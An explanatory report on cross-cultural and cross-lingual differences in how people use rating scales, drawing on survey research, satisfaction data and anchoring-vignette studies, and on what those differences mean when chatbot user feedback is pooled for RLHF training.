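# Cross-cultural and cross-lingual differences in rating behavior and their effect on pooled feedback

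## What pooled feedback is and how ratings can differ between groups

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT ask users to rate the answers, usually with small buttons under the text, and can use the ratings to train later versions. Pooled feedback is the dataset a company gets when it combines all its users' ratings without regard to group. A group here is a set of users who share a country or a language. A study that compares countries can divide the same users differently from one that compares languages, because Spanish speakers live in some twenty countries and people in India speak dozens of languages.

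### How human judgments train a chatbot

The language model inside a chatbot first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. At that stage it can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, begins with George W. Bush and continues with text about a governor, a senator and an executive order. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, contains only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

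Part of that further training rests on human judgments. The usual method goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The engineers first trained the model on example answers to teach it to answer prompts. They then had it write several answers to the same prompt and asked people which they preferred. From those preferences they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would rate an answer to a given prompt, expressed as a single number. Finally, the first model wrote answers to many prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the last two steps.

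Once the reward model is trained, it scores the chatbot's answers in place of people, so the chatbot can practice on far more answers than anyone could read. Any peculiarity in the ratings that the reward model picks up can then pass into the chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard formulation, in which the reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input but no information about the rater. This formulation treats all the feedback as coming from one person with some random noise, and disagreement between people counts as part of that noise. Some newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they still depend on the ratings in the same way.

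A reward signal is any score that engineers use in training to make some answers more likely and others less. A company usually combines several, and ratings from ordinary users are only one source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules of behavior, and whether users like them. The relative weight of the signals shapes the result, and in April 2025 OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert notes that some applications use such ratings only to compare versions of a model, and that professional raters produce the preference data for the most popular models. He also calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process, so outsiders can seldom tell how much users' ratings influenced a given chatbot.

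### Forms of explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, unlike behavior that isn't meant as a judgment, such as rephrasing a question.

Thumbs are the most common form of feedback. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them, typically a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, often followed by a short list of reasons or a comment box. Other forms include stars and numerical scores from 1 to 5. In an example from Lambert, 5 means an answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means it is acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. Thumbs, stars and scores are all absolute ratings, meaning that each applies to one item by itself.

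In a pairwise comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Sometimes the company also asks how much better it is, on a scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". If that scale has five points, a 4 means that B beat A, but B may still be a bad answer. Lambert writes that developers usually reduce these graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model.

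Numeric ratings and comparisons both have problems. Casper and colleagues point out that people find it hard to rate an answer's quality with a number, and that different raters use the numbers differently. Comparisons are easier to give, but they don't record how strong the preference is. In their example, an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. The evaluator values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value and counts them as 0 in the other 60%. Type B has a higher average value, 4, but type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system trained on comparisons will favor type A.

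Developers can also turn absolute ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. This is harmless if one person gave both scores, but if two people did, it assumes that a 4 means the same thing to both of them.

When Frik and colleagues showed a prototype with thumbs ratings to 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the text on the screen or the feature as a whole. They also found a five-star scale unclear in scope and too finely graded for the question. All of them lived in the United States and were fluent in English, so culture does not explain all of the confusion in a worldwide dataset.

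### Five explanations for one thumbs-down

Suppose a user in Brazil asks a chatbot, in Portuguese, for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, then gives the letter a thumbs-down. The company logs her request, the letter, the rating and the time, and perhaps her country and language. A higher rate of thumbs-down ratings from Brazil than from, say, Canada could have five different causes.

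One is taste, or what a group wants from an answer. The letter opens with the demand, but she, like most people she knows, expects a courteous paragraph first. A reader elsewhere might have praised the same letter for being direct. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes in general terms that human feedback reflects the people who give it, and that users in other languages or communities may prefer different answers.

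Or she may have thought the letter fairly good and still pressed thumbs-down. People differ in response style, a tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the question. When the only options are thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the relevant difference is in the rating threshold, which is how good an answer must seem for a person to rate it positively. If hers is high, a user with the same opinion of the letter but a lower threshold would have pressed thumbs-up.

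Whether a user rates an answer also depends on her willingness to give feedback. Most users don't press either button. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, attributes the scarcity of explicit labels to the fact that rating an answer brings the user little immediate benefit. Users who do rate answers may differ from those who don't. Suppose users in each of two countries receive a total of 1,000 answers and dislike 100 of them. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, each country produces 9 thumbs-ups. If 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down in one country and 2% do in the other, the logs contain 10 thumbs-downs from the first and 2 from the second. The share of negative ratings is then 53% in the first country and 18% in the second, although users in both were equally satisfied.

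Product design can have the same effect. Frik and colleagues found products that asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on phones. In a country where nearly everyone used the phone version, such a product would collect almost entirely negative feedback.

Feedback volume, the number of ratings a group supplies, affects how much this user's country counts in the pooled feedback, though it does not explain why she disliked her letter. Volume depends on how many people use the chatbot, how often they use it and how readily they rate. A country with a tenth as many users as another supplies twice as many ratings if its people rate twenty times as often. Willingness to give feedback therefore affects both which opinions enter the log and how many.

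The remaining possibility is that she is right. The Portuguese letter may cite a law that does not exist, or read like a clumsy translation, while the chatbot would have written a good letter in English. In that case anyone who reads Portuguese would have pressed thumbs-down, whatever their tastes or habits with rating scales. A gap between groups then reflects a real difference in the quality of the answers in each language.

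The log entry is the same in every case, and collecting more entries does not help much. A thousand such entries from Brazil could reflect a difference in taste, a strict threshold, a readiness to complain or bad Portuguese. Telling these causes apart requires information from outside the ratings log. A fluent reader can check the letter for errors, a survey can reach users who never press a button, and usage records show how many answers went unrated. Response style is harder to identify, because it shows only when people from different groups rate the same items or when one person rates many.

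Each cause calls for a different response. If the groups differ in taste, the company might write different letters for each. If the model makes errors in Portuguese, the company needs a better model in Portuguese, and it would leave the errors in place if it mistook them for a matter of taste. If the gap comes only from stricter rating thresholds, the answers don't need to change.

### Response styles on a five-point scale

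Survey researchers studied response styles long before chatbots existed. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management, describes the main ones in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022). People with an acquiescent response style tend to agree or answer positively whatever the content. Those with an extreme response style tend to pick the ends of the scale, and those with a middle response style tend to pick the middle. Harzing also lists a disacquiescent style, the tendency to disagree.

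In an invented example of these differences, four people read the same five answers, A to E. Each privately thinks that A is very poor, E is excellent, and the others are evenly spaced in between. They rate the answers from 1 to 5.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Share of 1s and 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 40% |
| Acquiescent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 40% |
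| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0% |

The last two columns are measures from *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), which applied them to people who each gave 36 ratings on a 1–5 scale. It used the mean rating as an index of acquiescence and the share of 1s and 5s as an index of extreme responding. The mean alone is a doubtful index, because a rater who averages 3.8 may be acquiescent or may have liked the answers more than the others did.

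If a company counts every rating of 4 or 5 as positive, the acquiescent rater approves of three answers, the middle rater approves of one, and the other two raters approve of two each. Comparing ratings across people causes a worse error. The acquiescent rater gave C a 4 and the middle rater gave D a 3, so C seems better than D, although all four people would pick D if asked to choose between them directly.

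One remedy is to standardize each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. The music study did this as a check. Standardizing removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they liked the whole set. It requires many ratings from each person, which paid raters supply but a user who clicks thumbs up or down once a year does not. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) reports that developers sometimes calibrate scores for each rater, though they do not always document it.

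### Country scores for culture

Researchers who try to explain why countries differ in rating behavior often use the scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who derived them from surveys of IBM employees in many countries between 1967 and 1973. The scores include individualism, the degree to which people put the individual before the group; uncertainty avoidance, a society's discomfort with ambiguity; and power distance, the extent to which a society's less powerful members accept that power is unequal. They are country averages, meant for comparing countries rather than describing individuals. A country can score high on individualism and still have millions of inhabitants who put their families first. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, Hofstede objected to a study that had counted 216 cases, replying that as a cross-cultural study it had two. Similarly, a score for Brazil may help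 explain an average across Brazilian chatbot users, but it cannot show why one of them pressed thumbs-down.

### The question for pooled feedback

Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward model cannot represent a diverse society and that, when preferences differ, the majority wins. Their argument concerns differences in taste, but some apparent disagreement may instead arise because groups use the rating scale differently or because the answers are worse in some languages. A minority of users may also supply most of the ratings if they complain more readily. The question is therefore when combining ratings from different countries and languages favors the largest or most vocal groups.

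## How people in different countries use rating scales in surveys

A single survey answer reflects both a person's opinion and their way of using the scale, so researchers look for response styles in answers to many largely unrelated questions. Someone who strongly agrees with one statement about taxes may have firm views on taxes, but if they also pick the end of the scale on religion, housework and immigration, they probably have a habit of picking ends. The questions usually use a Likert scale, a row of options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", most often in five or seven steps.

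### Measuring a response style

The traditional measure of extreme response style is the number of answers a person gives at either end of the scale. Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum, in *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures*, tested this count on 6,146 people from 36 countries against four alternatives: a modified count, the standard deviation of each person's answers, an index of dispersion, and an index of entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the options. The plain count was slightly more consistent than the others and slightly better at telling people apart. It rose with the variance of an attitude measure but was unrelated to its mean, which makes sense if people who favor the ends of a scale use both of them. An extreme style can therefore change a country's share of top scores without changing its average.

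Acquiescence is harder to measure, because a population may sincerely agree with a long list of statements. The usual safeguard is to ask about the same subject in both directions. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, did this with data from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which puts the same questions to people in many countries each year. They scored each person with this formula:

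acquiescence = ½ × [(agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of positively worded items + (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of negatively worded items]

A questionnaire with equal numbers of statements for and against a position can measure a respondent's habit of agreeing separately from their opinion. Suppose five statements favor mothers taking paid work and five oppose it, and each agreement scores +1 and each rejection −1. A respondent who agrees with the five in favor and rejects the five against averages 0, as does one with exactly the opposite views. One who agrees with all ten, contradicting herself five times, averages 1, and one who rejects all ten averages −1.

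Many surveys have no reversed items. According to *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, Peter Smith addressed this in 2004 by averaging each nation's answers over unrelated questions in seven earlier surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. Six of the surveys produced similar rankings of nations, with correlations between .5 and .7, although they had asked different people different questions. The seventh, whose ranking differed, had asked respondents to describe how other people in their society behave. Smith took the agreement among the six as a sign that nations differ substantially and fairly consistently in acquiescence.

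Studies that use the same term do not always measure the same thing, however. He, Bartram and colleagues, in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, point out that counting both "agree" and "strongly agree" as acquiescence makes the measure a weak form of extreme responding, while counting only "agree" moves it closer to middle responding. The two versions correlated at about .65 in their ISSP data, so a country's rank could shift somewhat because of the definition alone.

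### Country patterns

In a 2006 study of mail surveys in 26 countries, Harzing found large differences in all the main response styles. She describes the country clusters in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less readily and disagreed more readily than others. Those in southern Europe and most of Latin America did the reverse, and the French fell in between. Eastern Europe had no common pattern. Russians and Poles disagreed often and seldom chose the middle or the positive end of the scale, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the opposite.

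Japan had the lowest acquiescence, the highest disacquiescence and the highest use of the middle option of all 26 countries. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong also chose the middle often and the ends seldom, but their acquiescence was medium and their disacquiescence low. Malaysia and India were the opposite of China on nearly every measure, and Taiwan fell between these two patterns. A label such as "Asian response style" would therefore group together countries with opposite response patterns.

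Response styles can also vary within a country. The Malaysian respondents of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, and their response styles generally fell between those of Malays and those of people in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Respondents also gave more middle answers when the questionnaire was in English and more extreme ones when it was in their own language. People with better English gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, suggest that people who lack confidence in a foreign language prefer middle answers. Another explanation is cultural accommodation, in which people shift their answers toward the culture they associate with the questionnaire's language. The finding about English competence supports the first explanation, though people who speak better English may differ from their compatriots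 in other ways. Under either explanation, a user in Warsaw might score the same service differently depending on whether the rating form is in Polish or English.

The 2009 study gave questionnaires to 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries and compared five-point scales with seven-point scales. Respondents chose the middle and the ends less often on the seven-point scale, because those with mild opinions had more points in between to choose from. The longer scale barely reduced differences between countries in the tendency to agree or disagree.

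Translation can create a difference that looks like a response style. Harzing and colleagues cite an experiment in which people scored how strong certain rating labels sounded. "Good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87 in English, and their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. On those figures, the Japanese word for "good" is stronger than the English "very good", so a Japanese respondent who doesn't tick it may be no harder to please than an American who ticks "good".

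### How much variation lies between countries

The clusters describe averages, which can differ even when most of the variation is among people in the same country. Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the share of variation that lies between countries for 16 countries in ISSP surveys on five topics. Smith and colleagues did the same for 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. A cultural group could be a region, an ethnic group or a religious community within a nation.

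A third figure comes from the World Values Survey, a repeated study of beliefs and opinions around the world. In *Who's a yea-sayer?*, Posten and Steinmetz (2022) analyzed responses from about 76,500 people in 51 countries. They averaged each person's answers to 144 questions, on topics from politics to happiness, into one index of agreement. The variance of the index was 0.008 between countries and 0.039 within them, so differences between countries accounted for about 17% of the total variance.

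| Study | Coverage | Style | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 16 countries | Acquiescence | 12% on average, 4% to 23% by topic |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 16 countries | Extreme | 11% on average, 3% to 20% by topic |
| Smith and colleagues | 55 cultural groups | Acquiescence | 25% |
| Smith and colleagues | 55 cultural groups | Extreme | 26% to 28% |
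| Posten and Steinmetz | 51 countries | Average agreement | about 17% |

In every case, most of the variation lies within groups. Differences between groups can still matter a great deal in the average of a million ratings, because averaging cancels out individual differences but not a shared tendency.

The figures vary for several reasons. Van Dijk and colleagues could compare only countries in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, while Smith and colleagues also had samples from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. But Smith and colleagues recruited through researchers' social networks, community organizations and students' relatives, so some of the gap between their groups may come from who was easy to reach in each place. The World Values Survey index has no reversed items to cancel out opinion, so it may also reflect real differences in opinion between countries.

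Differences between countries in rating behavior also depend on the topic. Country explained 23% of the variance in acquiescence on questions about family life but only 4% on questions about the role of government. Van Dijk and colleagues had predicted larger differences on more personal topics, and 41 Dutch respondents had rated both family and social inequality as more personal than religion or national identity. The acquiescence results for family fit the prediction, but those for social inequality, where country explained 6% of the variance, did not. The researchers call their hypothesis only tentatively confirmed.

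### Changing the question format

Smith and colleagues tested whether acquiescence is a fixed national habit that appears however a question is asked. They gave the same people two question formats. In the first, respondents rated their agreement with 19 statements on a six-point scale. In the second, they read 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way, and rated how similar each was to themselves. In both formats, each person's acquiescence score was their average rating across all the items.

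Acquiescence on agree–disagree statements had little relation to acquiescence on portraits, among individuals or among cultural groups. It was higher on the statements in cultures that favor harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, and higher on the portraits in cultures that favor self-reliance and consistency. Individuals who saw themselves as self-reliant, consistent and different from others agreed less with the statements but rated more of the portraits as similar to themselves.

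Extreme responding was more stable. People and groups that used the ends of one scale tended to use the ends of the other, and much the same traits predicted extreme responding on both. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also varied the question format and found that differences in response style between nationalities were not stable across formats.

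Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are yet another format, so a country's rank on agree–disagree items is poor evidence of how readily its people press thumbs-up. Extreme style seems more likely to carry over from one scale to another, but it can't appear with only two buttons because both answers are endpoints. It could still affect star ratings, scores from 1 to 5 and graded comparisons.

### Competing explanations

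Van Dijk and colleagues correlated each response style with national characteristics in eight ISSP questionnaires and took the median correlations. Acquiescence was lower in countries with higher individualism (−.55), higher purchasing power (−.50) and higher scores on the United Nations human development index (−.52), which combines life expectancy, literacy and income. Extreme responding was unrelated to a country's general affluence. It was higher in countries where people avoid uncertainty more (.64) and lower where they report more satisfaction with their lives (−.55).

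The correlations for individualism and wealth are too similar to show which one matters. Rich countries tend to be individualist, well schooled and democratic, and each correlation is based on only four to 27 countries. Earlier studies also disagree on how acquiescence relates to power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Harzing found more acquiescence in countries where both were high. Smith and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Timothy Johnson and others that found more where both were low, and suggest that its results may have differed from Smith's 2004 results because it measured acquiescence in only ten nations.

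*Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008) used the World Values Survey to compare people both within and across countries. Within countries in most regions of the world, acquiescent and extreme responding were more common among older people and less common among people with more education and income. Both styles were most common in less developed countries. Across countries, low average IQ was the best predictor of extreme responding, and corruption was the best predictor of acquiescence. These last two results deserve little weight as explanations, because researchers dispute the national IQ figures and because both IQ and corruption vary with wealth and schooling.

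*Response styles in factual items* (He and Van de Vijver, 2016) reports a general response style even in yes-or-no answers to factual questions. The style was weaker among people with more education and better literacy, and in more developed countries. It was stronger when someone else was present at the interview or there was background noise. If interviews in some countries take place more often in crowded homes, some of what surveys record as national style may reflect interview conditions.

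Differences in education also limit how well national survey results apply to chatbot users. If a chatbot's users in a poorer country are younger and better educated than the people a national survey reaches, the survey will overstate their acquiescence and extreme responding.

Personality and trust are two other possible explanations. He and colleagues combined acquiescence, extreme responding, middle responding and socially desirable responding (answering to make oneself look good) into a single country-level factor. They compare it to a volume button that turns all of a person's answers up or down. Countries with more extreme and socially desirable responding scored higher on the factor, and those with more middle responding scored lower. Acquiescence contributed little.

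They then compared countries' response styles with personality scores from 113,480 working adults in 39 countries. The personality test asked respondents to choose the statement in each set that was most like them, so a habit of agreeing or of picking the ends of a scale could not affect the scores. Countries with a louder response style scored higher on being competitive and on reasoning from data, and lower on being modest, democratic and caring. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with other personality questionnaires, the results agreed only weakly, and they concluded that the links between personality and response style depend on the instrument.

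Posten and Steinmetz tested habitual trust, the general inclination to trust other people. In the World Values Survey data, trusting people agreed more across the 144 questions, with a correlation of .248, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The relation held among people in the same country, so trust may help explain why they differ in how much they agree. But a country's average level of trust did not significantly predict its average agreement. Posten and Steinmetz concede that trusting people in this dataset may sincerely hold more positive views on many of the topics.

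### The size of national acquiescence

The correlations of .5 to .7 in Smith's 2004 comparison suggest that countries whose respondents agree a lot in one survey will show the same pattern in the next. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) found a much weaker correlation. The study combined published averages for widely used questionnaires on anxiety, general health, self-esteem, motivation at school, commitment to an employer, fairness at work and leadership with four earlier indicators of acquiescence, for 18 measures in all. If national acquiescence were strong, a country with high averages on one measure would have high averages on the others. Across countries, the average correlation between measures was .096 (95% confidence interval .046 to .146), which corresponds to less than 1% of shared variance.

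Either figure could be inaccurate. Fischer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and note that averages copied from published articles contain errors, which would weaken the correlations. They also found signs that the older indicators measured more than a habit of agreeing. In countries where people gave high ratings to all the items in a well-known survey of values, workers also felt more obliged to stay with their employers (a correlation of .70), which suggests that people there may really have been more motivated.

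The effect of agreement bias is small but systematic. When Fischer and colleagues averaged all their measures into one agreement bias score for each of 41 countries, the score was lower in countries with higher human development (−.55) and more democratic institutions (−.63 on one index). Agreement bias would therefore somewhat exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries on questions where agreement is more common in poor countries, and understate it where agreement is more common in rich ones.

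### A published finding that depended on scale use

Differences in how people use rating scales can affect the conclusions of cross-country studies. In 2023, Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues used questionnaires with nine-point scales in 45 countries and reported that people's experiences of love grew more intense as countries developed, but less intense beyond a certain level of development. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalyzed the data in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*.

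One explanation uses a hypothetical example in which love is a continuous quantity and each number on the rating scale covers a range of it. People in country B use the middle numbers for a wide range, so someone with quite strong feelings answers 6. People in country C use them for a narrow range, so someone with the same feelings answers 8. People in country A use the numbers in an average way, and someone there who feels noticeably less than the person in B also answers 6. Comparing means would put A level with B, and C ahead of both.

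The reanalysis used two statistical models of the real data. The first assumed that the boundaries between the numbers were the same in every country. The second let each country have its own degree of extreme responding, which widened or narrowed the ranges for the middle numbers equally on both sides. The rise and fall that Sorokowski and colleagues had reported depends on a curvature term in the model. In the first model this term was −0.06, with a 95% credible interval from −0.10 to −0.02, which supports the curve. In the second it shrank to −0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.01, so a straight line or no relation at all were also consistent with the data.

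There may still be a curve, since most of the second interval lies below zero. Ulitzsch and colleagues claim only that differences in scale use may plausibly explain the result. They corrected only for extreme responding, and they recommend trying several corrections because each rests on different assumptions and nobody can tell in advance which suits a given dataset.

### Error or way of communicating

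Peterson and colleagues recount that researchers first treated response styles as measurement error to avoid or remove, and later also as expressions of individual character. In a 2004 paper, Smith argued that acquiescence is "an expression of the differing styles of communication that characterize specific national cultures". On this view, people who avoid open disagreement with their neighbors will also avoid it on a questionnaire, so a researcher who corrects for their tendency to agree removes real information about them.

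Van Dijk and colleagues agree with Smith, as do He and colleagues, who found that response styles correlated with personality even when measured with a personality test that response styles could not affect. If response styles were only quirks in how people use numbers, this correlation should not have appeared. However, the study's personality questionnaires agreed only weakly with each other, which makes this evidence less convincing.

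Smith and colleagues (2016) advise researchers to estimate response style in every cross-cultural study, and to decide whether to remove it based on what they want to measure. Removing it can overcorrect. For example, in a study of whether some societies value harmony more than others, correcting for acquiescence might remove part of the difference being studied.

For anyone combining ratings from several countries, the two camps differ less than they seem to. Both would warn against treating a 3 from one country as equal to a 3 from another, but they would disagree about whether a correction also removes part of what the rater meant.

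### Customer satisfaction by country

Satisfaction surveys resemble chatbot ratings more than questions about values do, because people judge a product they have used. *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (Moss, 2018) compares satisfaction scores. It was written for Ipsos, a market-research company that sells multi-country surveys and advice on adjusting the results, and so has a commercial interest in both the problem and the remedy. Ipsos reissued the paper in 2026 with data it gathered for clients between 2020 and 2025.

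In the original data, the share of customers who gave a score of 8, 9 or 10 ranged across supermarkets, retail banks and car companies from 27% to 61% in Japan and from 78% to 83% in Puerto Rico. When 36 markets were ranked by the share of people who gave banks a 9 or 10, Panama and Puerto Rico were at the top and Japan was last. In the newer data, Japan still has the lowest average score for willingness to recommend a company. It also ranks last in the share of employees who are proud of their employer and in how close people feel to brands.

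The larger dataset weakens the regional stereotypes. Ipsos had earlier described Asian markets as low scorers and Latin American ones as high scorers, but Moss now calls such generalizations too reductive. On willingness to recommend, Thailand and the Philippines are near the top and Brazil is near the bottom. In Africa, English-speaking markets tend to score higher than French-speaking ones. A country's rank can also change with the question. Romania is second from the top in the share of customers who gave 9 or 10 for satisfaction but close to the bottom on recommendation, so national rating habits cannot fully explain its scores.

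Answers to questions about society fit the pattern even less well. Indonesia agreed more than any other market that the world is changing too fast and that women's main role is to be good mothers and wives, but it was among the markets that agreed least that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful. Japan agreed least that the world is changing too fast, but ranked in the middle on whether the economy is rigged. People evidently respond to the content of the question as well as to the scale.

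Moss acknowledges that expectations, competition and market maturity also affect scores and are hard to separate from response style. One remedy she proposes is to ask customers whether the service was better or worse than they expected and adjust the scores accordingly. This assumes that expectations are the same in every country, which is in doubt.

In surveys generally, rating habits are hard to separate from real opinions. Reversed items can reveal a habit of agreeing, because nobody can sincerely hold two opposite views. There is no comparable check for extreme responding, since a person who answers 5 to every question about religion, family and politics may simply have strong convictions. In the satisfaction data, customers in Panama and Japan were also rating different banks, so the lower scores in Japan could reflect worse service as well as stricter rating.

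## Experiments in which different groups rate the same item

Researchers can remove part of the uncertainty in comparisons like the one between bank customers in Panama and Japan by having everyone rate the same thing. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to one such technique, starts from the principle that measurement means comparing an object with a standard. Researchers can check some survey answers against an outside standard, such as public records of who voted or medical tests of people's health. No record shows how satisfied a customer ought to be, so researchers create a standard by asking every respondent to rate the same item, usually a vignette, which is a short description of an imagined person.

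Suppose people in two countries read about an employee who hands in every report two days late, then rate her reliability from 1 to 5. If the average is 2 in one country and 3 in the other, the employee can't be the cause, because both groups read about the same one. The two groups may use the scale differently, but the translation may also be harsher in one language, or people in one country may care more about deadlines.

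### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed using vignettes to correct people's ratings of themselves. One of their examples is political efficacy, the sense of having a say in government. Respondents first rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then answer the same question about several imagined people, in random order. Everyone in the vignettes lacks clean drinking water, but they differ in what they can do about it:

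- Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and seems likely to win.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but she thinks it would be futile because the government is certain to win.
- Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

The researcher then looks at where each respondent's own rating falls among the ratings she gave to the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions. A respondent scores 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and Jane, 4 if level with Jane, 5 if between Jane and Alison, 6 if level with Alison and 7 if above her. Here are two invented respondents:

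| Respondent | Moses | Jane | Alison | Herself | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Mei's raw score for how much say she has is higher than Rosa's. But Mei gives high scores to everyone, including a man who can't vote, and rates herself the same as Jane. Rosa rates herself above Jane, so her corrected score is higher than Mei's.

King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted the ruling party out of office in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Yet the Mexican respondents reported less say in government than the Chinese ones. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. King and colleagues had no exact measure of political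 efficacy to check against, and they caution that the result describes only the people and provinces they surveyed. Still, the corrected order is what one would expect from the two political systems.

The correction assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. Someone who feels inferior to those people might require more of herself before saying that she has "a lot of say", and the correction would then misplace her. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette the same way, apart from random error. This fails if some readers think Alison's influence comes from the election and others think it comes from her personal connections. King and colleagues advise researchers to describe concrete behavior and test the wording beforehand, which makes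 the assumptions more plausible but does not guarantee them.

Because vignettes also make a survey longer, King and colleagues developed a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some respondents. It estimates thresholds, the points at which a person moves from one answer to the next, and lets them vary with characteristics such as country or age. They illustrate thresholds with the word "elderly", which people might use from age 40 in a country where people die young and from a much later age in a rich one. For *Comparability of self rated health*, Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004) collected health self-ratings from 3,012 adults in China, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, but vignette ratings from only 406 of them.

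### Thirty imagined people in 20 countries

Vignettes can also reveal a person's response style, because someone who gives all sorts of imagined people extreme ratings probably does so out of habit. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) used vignettes to study conscientiousness, the trait of being orderly, responsible, hard-working and self-controlled. They were investigating why people in poorer countries with shorter lives report more conscientiousness, even though conscientious individuals tend to be better off and live longer.

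The data came from 2,965 university students in 20 countries, with separate samples from Beijing, Changchun and Hong Kong in China. The students rated themselves on six aspects of conscientiousness, then rated 30 imagined people who ranged from very low to very high on those aspects. The scales had five positions between opposite descriptions, such as "spontaneous, careless, thoughtless" and "cautious, reflective, careful".

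Mõttus and colleagues measured extreme responding with this formula:

extreme responding = (number of 1s and 5s) ÷ (number of 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s)

A student who gave eight 1s, five 2s, three 3s, four 4s and ten 5s would score 0.67, because 18 of the 27 answers other than 3 were 1s or 5s. A separate index was the share of middle answers, which for this student is 3 out of 30, or 0.10. Students who often chose 1 or 5 for one half of the vignettes also tended to do so for the other half, whether they were praising or criticizing the person described. The four correlations between the halves ranged from .36 to .59.

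The average score for extreme responding ranged from 0.49 in Hong Kong to 0.72 in Changchun, so the lowest and highest samples were both from China. South Korea, Germany and Japan were also low, and several African and Southeast Asian samples were high. Translation can't explain all of these differences, because students in Hong Kong and Beijing read the same Chinese text but scored 0.49 and 0.64. Swiss and Burkinabe students, who read the same French text, scored 0.64 and 0.71. Differences between samples accounted for only 8.2% of the variance in students' scores.

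An extreme response style can raise a group's average if most of its members are above the midpoint. In nearly all the samples, students rated themselves as more conscientious than not, so a preference for the ends of the scale would turn 4s into 5s more often than 2s into 1s. Samples that responded more extremely did report more conscientiousness, with a rank correlation of .70.

To correct for response style, Mõttus and colleagues estimated the rank each sample would have if conscientiousness depended only on its extreme and middle responding. They then ranked the samples by how far each one was above or below its estimate. In the table, the sample ranked 22 is the most conscientious.

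| Sample | Extreme responding | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.49 | 9 | 20 |
| South Korea | 0.56 | 2 | 9 |
| Germany | 0.58 | 10 | 18 |
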